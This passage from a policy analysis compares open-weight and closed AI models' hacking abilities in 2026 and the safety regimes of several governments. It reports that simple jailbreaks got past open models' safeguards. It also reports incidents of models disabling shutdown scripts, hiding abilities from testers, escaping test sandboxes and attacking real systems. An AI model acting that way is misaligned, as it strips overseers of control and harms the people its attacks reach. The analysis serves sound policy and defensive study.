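The critics assume that the United States and China are in the last situation, and they may be right. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a rational pause currently appears limited, but they cite surveys and expert statements to argue that it is growing. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so their optimism about a pause deserves some caution. Their model still shows a gap in the objection, because the critics treat losing the race as the worst possible result.

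How a rival responds also depends on the size of the lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a country far behind, or only moderately hostile, won't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. A leader facing such a rival has time to work on safety, but one with a capable and hostile rival close behind has less, and may need to offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager) examines a pact in which the leader shares some of its other discoveries and the rival agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology.

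## Do openly released models cancel the gains?

Governments can agree to restrict a dangerous technology only while they control who gets it, and they lose that control once a company publishes a model's weights. Critics therefore argue that safeguards on closed models achieve little if an equally capable downloadable model follows within months and users can remove its safeguards, because anyone who wants to misuse AI can use that model instead.

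*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made this argument in June, while the US government was still restricting Anthropic's two best models. Uren read the Five Eyes' warning that month as an admission that it was no longer possible to limit AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users, and agreed.

A stronger example came in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits (working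 attacks on software flaws) without human help, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April. A model with that ability was free to download less than five months later. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if Z.ai looks careless, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Openly released models leave some gains intact. The repair of ChatGPT Agent still protects its users from hijacking, no matter which model the attacker has, and Z.ai's release of a model does not weaken OpenAI's sandboxes. Theft protection loses part of its value, since a stolen model is worth having only while it is better than the freely available ones. The gains most at risk are safeguards against malicious customers and the staged release of powerful models. The value of both depends largely on the open-weight gap, the time between a capability appearing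 in a closed model and in a freely downloadable one.

### How far behind are open models at hacking?

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. Internal tests of models released from January to September 2025 had put the gap at 6 to 10 months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each of which every model attempted five times. The tasks range from ones a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to ones that require ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The higher figure comes from simulated networks. In ten runs on one of them, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.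 UK AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its methods to them.

A shorter gap does not necessarily mean that open models are closer to the leaders in ability, because the leaders are also improving faster. If an open model is *g* months behind and the length of hacking task that the leaders can complete doubles every *d* months, the open model can complete tasks about 2^(−*g*/*d*) times as long as theirs. With UK AISI's earlier estimate of eight months for the doubling time, the 2025 gap means open models could complete tasks 42% to 59% as long as the leaders could. With its later estimate of 4.7 months, the figure for the 2026 gap is 36% to 55%. By this rough calculation, open models were no closer to the leaders in ability. The shorter gap still left defenders less time,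 because faster AI progress does not by itself help a hospital, for example, install patches faster.

The British and American institutes ran the next test together. They released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights. They tested the model on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

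| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers in ten attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. A criminal with an ordinary account would face those safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The most useful model for a criminal may therefore be an open one, even when it is months behind the closed models. A success rate of one in ten is also a greater risk if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 65% chance of at least one takeover.

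Repeated attempts are cheap. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The low price of DeepSeek's model didn't matter much because the model was too weak. It did worse on The Last Ones than a second-tier closed model seven months older.

Moonshot published the weights of a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that Kimi matched the June model on three new ranges with better defences, although neither model completed the institute's hardest range. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) adds that each successful attack cost about $42 and that the testers did not need a jailbreak. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the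 capability open to everyone has risen. The rise in capability matters more for defenders, because a steady five-month gap is much less tolerable when open models can take over company networks than when they can do little damage.

### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates of the lag range from three to ten months. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined several hacking tests into one index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the leading closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability and put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several more figures.

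| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, best open model | 3 months |
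| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, best American open model | 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the date of measurement. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the same model was 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so it is much smaller just after a release than just before one.

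The measured gap also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counts only those the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Including restricted models such as Mythos Preview could give a longer gap.

The secrecy of the questions probably explains much of the rest. Developers can prepare their models for a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, so a model with a high score may not do as well on unfamiliar work. The gap was about four months longer on private benchmarks, which suggests that general indexes built largely on public tests make open models look more capable than they are.

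The evidence conflicts on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in other areas. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they are, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a model from February in hacking but only one from December overall. The two comparisons use different models, tests and dates, so a government planning its cyber defences should assume a lag of about four to seven months and prepare for a shorter one.

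### What did defenders do with the time?

The main reply to the objection is that trusted defenders can use a dangerous ability first during the gap, which UK AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". A flaw they fix stays fixed, whatever model an attacker later downloads. On this view, restricting Mythos Preview was not meant to keep its abilities rare for long.

Defenders used the time before GLM-5.3's release to look for flaws, and members of Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But a vulnerability remains dangerous until the software's maintainers write a patch and users install it, and there is no comparable public figure for how many were fixed this way before the release.

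A repair can even help attackers for a while. Open-source projects often publish a fix before they ship it to users, and anyone can study the fix to work out the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on this delay, known as the "patch gap". GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A victim could have lost files and saved passwords just by loading a web page. As defenders find more flaws, they will publish more fixes, so vendors need to deliver each fix sooner after publishing it.

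Governments prepared more slowly than the companies. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were delaying preparations. The head start lasted less than five months, and the US clearinghouse for vulnerabilities opened about three months into it.

Some people called a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. Lambert still thinks the reported strain on emergency responders looks like "the system working", because more people and money are going into repairs, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. A disclosure may mean that a defender found the flaw before an attacker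 did, so the number of disclosures can't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The attacks that British officials have linked to cheap open models used known weaknesses, so for many organisations the useful preparation was ordinary patching, which needs no privileged access to AI.

The safeguards gave defenders time to prepare, but defenders got less from it than they could have. That is a reason to plan for the next gap in advance. It is only weak evidence that the safeguards were pointless, because without them attackers would have had the same ability in April.

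### What open weights offer defenders

Any attempt to restrict open models has to weigh the benefits that would be lost, several of which UK AISI lists. An organisation can run an open model privately, without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular job. The provider can't change or withdraw it. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of the institute's own.

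A model that nobody can withdraw is very useful to security teams. Foreign members of Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 overnight because of a decision in Washington, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, The Decoder reports. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people securing their own systems.

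Open models may not help with every attack, but safeguards that users can remove will mostly restrain people who were not going to misuse the model anyway. UK AISI found that the light safeguards in its tests were easy to avoid. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers usually just had to ask again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks set by the safety non-profit SaferAI.

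### Limits on chips and on the release of weights

A government can't recall a published model, but it can try to slow the development of the next one, and the most established method is to limit exports of advanced chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. China's smaller share probably helps explain why its developers are behind, though the figures can't separate the effect of export limits from that of American companies' greater wealth.

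Chip limits work less well when developers can improve a model without training a new one from scratch. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage in which a developer refines a model's skills and behaviour. If so, Z.ai used an existing base model to go from well behind the closed leaders in hacking to strong exploit-building abilities in about two months. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) also remarks that the model is small for its performance. Chip limits have no effect on Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model.

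The United States could instead control the weights. In June it used export law to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models. This worked because Anthropic ran the models and could turn them off. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, so export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. The government would therefore have to restrict weights before publication. A licence requirement could stop Amazon from publishing a dangerous model, but it would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models are stronger, and it might push American users to Chinese models.

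Such a licence would probably also be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. The question is hypothetical for now because the White House's review framework exempts open models.

### Duties on hosts and filtered training data

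Few people own the hardware to run the largest open models, so many users rent access from cloud companies. A government could require cloud companies on its territory to check their customers, watch for attacks and refuse to serve certain models. This would restore some of the controls that a closed developer has, even if the model came from abroad.

Duties on hosts would inconvenience amateurs more than serious criminals, who can rent computing power in another country or run a private copy that nobody monitors. The obstacle also shrinks as models that run on consumer hardware improve. Epoch AI found in 2025 that these models matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. Duties on hosts might therefore add some months to the open-weight gap for less capable attackers, which could be worthwhile if the checks are cheap.

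A more lasting approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, so that there is nothing for a user to unlock. UK AISI tested this in October 2026 on open-weight protein models and found that filtering removed the unwanted ability without much damage to the models' other abilities. But the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, because a user with the right data may be able to teach the model what its developer left out. The method still makes misuse harder for someone who lacks the data or the skill.

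Filtering seems less promising against hacking. Dangerous biology is a fairly narrow subject, but much of the knowledge an attacker needs is also needed to write and repair software. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 described the model's cyber capabilities as "emergent" from work on coding. Filtering also depends on developers choosing to do it or a government compelling them, and for the strongest open models that government is China's.

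### Can the United States stop distillation?

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) since late 2024. The companies allegedly got around regional blocks through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked.

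The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another and with cloud providers. A government can help most with sharing intelligence, because a campaign spread over several companies may look harmless to each of them. Altering answers is riskier, because a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it, which is serious if that customer is repairing software.

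How much this would slow open models depends on how much they rely on distillation. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' development, and write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days, including the three days before the recall, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, that data could have shaped only the final stage of training. It could still have mattered, since GLM-5.3 shows how much a late stage can add.

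Chinese developers went quiet for two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, and many observers took this as proof that the developers depended on copying. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese site ifeng, 佘 (She Zongming, 2026) argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro refutes this because it improved despite those defences. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to original changes in the model's architecture. The commentary is right that distillation can't explain all of the progress, but Moonshot might have used outputs it had collected earlier or found new ways around the defences.

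Safeguards on closed models may also limit what a distiller can copy. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits than at other work. A plausible reason is that American services block most requests for exploits, which leaves few examples to learn from. If so, the safeguards delayed the spread of hacking ability to open models as well as its use by customers. Any delay was short, since GLM-5.3 could build exploits a month later.

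## How do national priorities differ, and does it matter for security?

The strongest open models come from China, so how hard they are to misuse depends partly on what the Chinese government wants its developers to prevent. Until recently, it mainly wanted them to prevent forbidden political content. Governments can all call for "safe AI" while protecting different things. The US government worries most about losing its technological lead, the British government about threats to national security, and the European Union about rights and fair markets.

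### What each government sets out to protect

The Trump administration named its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Executive Order 14409 adds cyber defence as an aim, but keeping the lead over China still comes first. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow development when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Trump said afterwards that he still intended to outpace China. Days later, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

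Britain has focused more on finding out what models can do. Oliver Ilott, then director of its institute, argued in 2024 that the "core problem for governments is one of ignorance". The institute therefore concentrated on the most severe harms from the most advanced models and left everyday problems to other departments. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, mostly written in late 2024, puts the British institute's funding at £100 million through 2030 and the American institute's budget at $10 million.

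The EU's AI Act has a much broader purpose. Its first article aims both to support a single market for trustworthy AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. One of the five specialised units in the Commission's AI Office works on frontier safety, according to Digital Watch. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 adds the goal of technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. That goal can conflict with strict enforcement, because blocking an American model may leave European companies without a good replacement.

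India, Japan and Singapore concentrate on widening access to AI and encouraging its use. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include the principle of "innovation over restraint", and the government subsidises computing power for start-ups and researchers. Japan's AI law of 2025 promotes research and use and sets no penalties. Many members of Japan's safety institute work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry, which gives the institute current expertise but could make it reluctant to criticise their employers. Singapore made an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, its safety institute and led work on a guide to AI governance for Southeast Asia.

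These priorities make sense for countries that buy most of their frontier AI from abroad. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, foreign customers lost access to them and had no say in the decision. A government that relies on foreign models may reasonably fear losing access as much as it fears misuse.

### Two institutes drop "safety" from their names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same month, Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit that called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI.

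The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It now has instructions to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to guard against foreign rules that would burden American companies. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's priorities had included standards for authenticating content, such as watermarks to combat AI-generated misinformation.

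Experts told Axios that a narrow definition might leave out ethical problems such as biased decisions, and that it was unclear which work governments would drop. Sestito of HiddenLayer worried that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship, although it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. Axios also reported that the American institute might soon lose staff.

Renaming the institutes seems to have done little damage to the three kinds of security. The best-documented repairs, to ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's classifiers, became public after both institutes had changed their names. UK AISI launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 and later investigated why Mythos 5 attacked real people, so it did not abandon work on loss of control. The main losses were in work on bias and misinformation, which matters but does little to stop theft, jailbreaks or escaped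 agents.

The change may matter more for trust in CAISI abroad. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models measured how easily attackers could hijack the models and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. A Chinese developer could dismiss even the sound security findings as propaganda, because CAISI's job also includes promoting American companies.

### China's rules began with content

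China's binding rules for AI services grew out of its controls on online speech. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to assess the security of any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values", and they forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state.

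A technical standard from 2024 sets a test for this. It lists 31 risks, beginning with political ones, and requires the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer.

A company can't legally launch such a service without registering it, which gives the CAC a power that UK AISI lacks. But the test mostly measures how a model answers plain questions, while UK AISI's experts spend hours trying to break a model's safeguards. The measures apply only to services for the public in China, so they don't cover an agent that a developer runs in its own laboratory, and they do little to constrain people abroad who download a model's weights.

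China has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content, on services that imitate human companions and on agents. The agent guidelines of May 2026 require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk, and users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

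An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI. The article commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and supervision, but it sets no specific security duties for frontier developers. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials have recently announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, which could include such duties.

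Chinese courts may put pressure on developers sooner. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which the provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. But under the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe relative to its users. A company that released a poorly contained agent could therefore find it harder to blame the customer.

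### How China came to plan for loss of control

The CAC has overseen three editions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which recommends measures to developers and users but carries no penalties. The 2024 edition warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition described a sudden leap in intelligence and added a principle of "preventing loss of control". The framework therefore covered loss of control before the third edition, which Thorbecke credits with adding this risk.

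China's government issued the third edition of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the country's annual cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written by the technical committee TC260, describes less hypothetical risks than earlier editions did. They include models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of isolation and into real systems to improve their test scores. The preface also warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement and could advance beyond human control.

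The same document covers the other two kinds of security. It warns that flaws in chips and computing platforms could let someone steal or alter a model's weights. It acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't update every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily check their safeguards.

TC260's priorities are still distinctly Chinese. It makes promoting innovation the "first priority", and it describes the harm from jailbreaks mostly as "illegal information", which in China includes political speech. It also lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk, whereas American officials regard them as a security measure.

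Senior political support for this concern has grown. In July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

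The foreign ministry had dismissed American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering" only two months earlier. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. That view fits the government's conduct fairly well, since the government has planned for escaped agents without accepting that it should build AI more slowly.

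China has no single equivalent of UK AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and policy groups that represents the country in discussions with foreign institutes. The network can draw on more expertise than one office could, but it has no central team with a clear duty to attack each new model before release. Chinese safety research is still growing. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

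### What Chinese developers test and publish

Public safety reports were rare until the autumn of 2026. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers published safety reports for only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models. Documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models mentions safety less often than documentation for Meta's and Google's models, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). That comparison counts keywords, so it measures disclosure, not how well the models resist misuse.

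Five leading companies have since done more.

| Developer and model | New step | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Hy4 | Published an 81-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) with outside tests; limited hacking material in training data | A user with the weights and the right data may be able to restore the missing skills |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | Paid for an outside test of whether the model could escape human control | Users can bypass the safeguards |
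| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced the model's hacking ability | UK AISI still found it comparable to Mythos 5 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Reviewed security before releasing the weights in stages | Simple techniques usually got past its safeguards |
| Alibaba, latest flagship | Added guardrails; kept the more powerful version closed | Outsiders can't examine the closed version's weights |

Tencent's choice of training data is probably the most useful of these steps for an open model. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company wanted to reduce misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research. Tencent (2026) announced that it would publish Hy4's weights, so training the model to refuse harmful requests would have offered little protection on its own.

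DeepSeek's test gave its outside evaluator more independence than many Western tests do. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto them, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, 2026). The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. By contrast, OpenAI controlled what METR's researchers could see of the Hugging Face attack. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's test found improvements but that people could still get around the safeguards.

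A month earlier, a Chinese safety group had found more specific problems in DeepSeek's latest model. The model could turn off shutdown software, exploit weak monitoring and obey deceptive instructions on long tasks, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), but its controls were stronger than those of earlier versions. Containment failures occur in Chinese models as well as American ones, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 also got past a UK AISI testing sandbox in August.

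Moonshot's case shows why outsiders need to check the precautions that developers publish. Moonshot may have reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, since the original model could have been even stronger, but UK AISI's tests showed that the publicly available model still had a dangerous level of that ability.

It is hard to know how much credit the Chinese government deserves for these steps. They came only a few weeks after the third framework, which recommends several of them. But companies also had their own reasons, including the incidents at American developers and the need to reassure foreign customers. No known Chinese rule required any of these companies to publish a report on loss of control.

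### Priorities and the three kinds of security

Each government protects some kinds of security much better than others, and its priorities explain a good part of the pattern.

| Government | Theft protection | Misuse resistance | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A high priority, because theft would erode its lead; help for companies is voluntary | Strong on hacking; the rules for reviews are secret | Weak for agents inside companies |
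| United Kingdom | Security agencies advise; few public results | The strongest public testing, but no power to order repairs | The strongest public research, but no power to investigate |
| European Union | Developers must provide adequate security | Developers must test against attacks | Developers must assess and report risks; few staff to check |
| China | The framework warns of weight theft, but leading developers publish many of their weights | Strict on political content; weaker on hacking and biology | A growing concern, so far mostly in guidelines |
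| India, Japan and Singapore | A low priority, with few frontier models to protect | Mostly guidance and testing tools | Little so far |

The biggest gap that countries share is in oversight of work inside AI companies. The EU and California have rules that cover some of this work, but no government is known to routinely test developers' unreleased agents. Each government depends on developers that don't want inspectors in their laboratories. Disagreements over values explain little of the gap, since American, Chinese and European officials all want humans to keep control of AI.

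Different values matter more for misuse resistance. A Chinese model may refuse to answer a question about a political protest and then help attack a company's network. Developers train refusals for particular subjects, so strictness about one kind of request is weak evidence of strictness about another. If the CAC added hacking and biological weapons to its compulsory tests, and tested for them as rigorously as it does for existing subjects, it could improve the safeguards on many of the world's open models, although users could still remove those safeguards.

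The two leading countries also differ on protecting models from theft. The US government wants to stop Chinese companies from obtaining American models, while many Chinese companies release their own openly. An American agency can improve security at OpenAI and Anthropic without China's help, but theft protection can't stop criminals from using a Chinese model that anyone can download.

### A count of 24 countries

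The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) is the broadest attempt to compare national preparations. It grades 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas: institutions, technical evaluation, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. Countries receive one of five grades on each indicator, and the top two count as "relatively stable arrangements".

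| Arrangement | Share of countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Red-teaming and safety audits | Less than 40% |
| Managing what agents may do and tracing their actions | About one-third |
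| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Less than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About one-quarter |
| Limiting risks when companies deploy models | About one-fifth |

Governments have found it easier to write standards than to check whether anyone follows them. Income explains part of the difference between countries. The 13 high-income countries did better overall, and especially on safety research and evaluation, than the other 11, which include China and India.

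The figures on incident reporting may even overstate how widespread it is. Six of the 24 countries have stable reporting, but the assessors counted EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, so a single law could account for up to half of the six.

The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, as are the main authors, who work at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was a co-lead. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Baidu, which have an interest in how governments regulate AI. Foreign groups such as SaferAI and the British Standards Institution also contributed. The assessment gives no overall scores or ranking, which leaves less room to favor any one country.

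The method is a bigger limitation than the authorship. The assessors looked for public documents, such as laws, official reports and enforcement decisions, and did not measure whether models had become harder to steal or misuse. A country can get the top grade for its laws partly by penalising one AI product, even if the case was about privacy. Secret programmes do not count towards a grade, so the White House's unpublished review framework could not have helped the American grades. The count is good evidence that many countries lack public reporting systems, but weak evidence of which countries have secure models.

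### Gaps or insurance?

Many experts want governments to coordinate more closely. The World Internet Conference argues that the same model can get different results under different tests, which makes the findings hard for companies and regulators to use. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for governments to align their testing of frontier models. Microsoft sells AI in many countries and would save money if one set of tests satisfied them all. Reducing duplication would also benefit the public, because skilled testers are scarce and have less time to look for new flaws when they repeat another institute's work.

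Critics raised a similar objection to the first safety institutes, whose work overlapped with that of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The overlap is most wasteful in paperwork, because four governments that ask for the same facts in different formats learn no more than one would.

Repeated testing is still often worthwhile. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had done a very large search, and CAISI found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent after its release. Testers with different skills and aims are likely to miss different things. If every government used the same tests, developers could learn to pass them, and a mistake in them would affect everyone.

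Differences between laws also provide some insurance, because one jurisdiction's rules can still apply when another's are repealed or miss a model. President Trump ended the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office in 2025, but the EU's duties on the same American developers still took effect that August. Digital Watch had warned in 2024 that the US AI Safety Institute was vulnerable to a change of government because it depended on a presidential order. The EU's compute threshold is also lower than California's, so it probably covers several Claude models that California's law misses.

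Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the break-in it suffered because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the forensic work, according to The Straits Times. If every government had imposed the American restrictions, the defenders would have had weaker tools. Attackers would also have had fewer capable models to misuse, so the example doesn't show that looser rules are better overall.

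Differences in national priorities help most with finding flaws and trying out rules, because one country's success can benefit others. They help least where security depends on the weakest protection, as with models that have hacking abilities and that anyone can download. Governments could disagree about speech, privacy and industrial policy and still agree on a few minimum protections against hacking, biological weapons and escaped AI agents.

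Suspicion makes even that harder. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure. The Trump administration is considering whether to require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). A rival government has strong reasons to look for flaws in a model. But the model becomes more secure only if someone tells the developer about a flaw, and the rival's intelligence services may prefer to keep it for their own use.

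## What has cooperation between governments achieved?

Allied governments have fewer reasons than rivals to keep flaws secret, and since 2023 they have held four large summits, formed a network of testing institutes and signed agreements between pairs of countries. Most of the repairs that followed came from British and American testers working directly with developers, while the larger groups have mainly improved testing methods. In September 2026 the White House interrupted some of the British work just by asking two companies to hold back their models.

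### A network without power over developers

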